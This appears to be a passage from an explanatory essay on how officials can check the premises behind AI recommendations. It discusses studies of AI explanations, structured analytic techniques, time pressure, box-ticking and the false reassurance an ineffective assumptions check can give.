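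The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations help people only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. That would fit the poor result for SHAP. Knowing that the living area raised the predicted price by $20,000 does not help a buyer check whether the prediction is right. By the same argument, when an AI recommends the gas reserve, the name of the engineer's report behind its figure for the share of the loss prevented is more useful than a paragraph about its reasons.

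The experiment does not show that highlighting the premises a recommendation depends on improves policy decisions. The researchers knew the house prices, so they could calculate which information people had failed to use. They based the new explanation on estimates from an earlier group of participants. A government that builds one gas reserve has no such record of estimates and outcomes. It would have to ask its officials what they already know and have the AI highlight what they don't know, a much cruder method.

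People may also fail to learn from an AI even when its advice improves their decisions. In a separate analysis of people trying to spot deepfake videos, Guo and colleagues found that AI predictions raised accuracy but hardly changed how much useful information in the videos' features people left unused. Because people had barely improved at using the evidence themselves, they would probably struggle to notice when the AI was wrong.

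### Time pressure

Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts consider structured techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Defenders reply that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit the paper and have to agree on it, but neither side offered measurements.

The survey of 80 analysts found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques. This weakens the claim that busy analysts are more likely to skip them, but it does not show that the techniques are quick. If nearly everyone at the agency was short of time, comparing the busiest analysts with the rest would reveal little.

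A short check on a large decision needs only a small chance of success to be worth the delay. Delaying the gas reserve costs about 14 million euros a month, or about half a million a day. A one-day meeting to challenge the AI's assumptions would justify that delay if it had more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing a 600 million euro mistake. The same meeting could easily be a waste of time for a routine decision worth a few thousand euros, so a rule requiring a full check of all AI advice would be hard to defend.

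An AI can reduce the time it takes to list assumptions. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well language models generate hypotheses, includes an assumptions check among the skills a model can use. The model looks for implicit assumptions and develops alternatives from the fragile ones. But the test compares the quality of hypotheses, not the decisions of people who read them. Officials still need time to verify the listed assumptions.

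### Box-ticking

A check done mechanically can satisfy a rule without changing anybody's mind. Artner and colleagues accept this objection and say the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". The National Intelligence Council papers that listed assumptions without considering alternatives may be examples.

*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) found a similar pattern among machine learning practitioners. Many spent more time understanding and justifying the computational steps in reports about language models than reflecting on the premises and conclusions behind them. Some used checklist-style risk assessment tools. A few said that these tools required them to make assumptions in their answers but usually had no way to record the evidence for those assumptions. One practitioner supported software that would automatically check and score all assumptions.

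A minister could not tell from a score of 85 per cent whether the false 15 per cent included the chance of a supply cut. On a better form, the checker would record the evidence behind each premise, what happens to the recommendation if the premise is false, and what they did to find out. The CIA paper built around four assumptions covered much of this. Filling in a longer form can also become routine, so a manager should sometimes pick an entry and ask to see the evidence.

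Supporters of structured techniques say that these methods are valuable even if they do not improve accuracy, because they make the reasoning visible. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they force analysts to articulate their reasoning and challenge their assumptions. This argument is good if the record is accurate, because a colleague can then find the weak point. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, however, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables, so a reviewer who checked only those tables would have missed the actual reasons for the conclusions.

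### False reassurance

An ineffective check may also do harm by making people more confident. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy did not get people to re-examine their assumptions properly and sometimes increased their confidence in the view they already preferred. A key assumptions check could have the same effect if the team that wrote the advice simply agrees that its assumptions are sound.

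The more often a check catches false premises, the more reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI's advice depends on a false premise, and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check finds such premises half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 11 per cent. If it finds them only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 18 per cent.

Officials will usually not know which of these describes their own check. They could estimate it by occasionally including a report with a known false premise, without telling the checkers, and counting how often they catch it. The false premise should be as hard to spot as a real mistake, since a team that catches only obvious ones would overestimate its skill.
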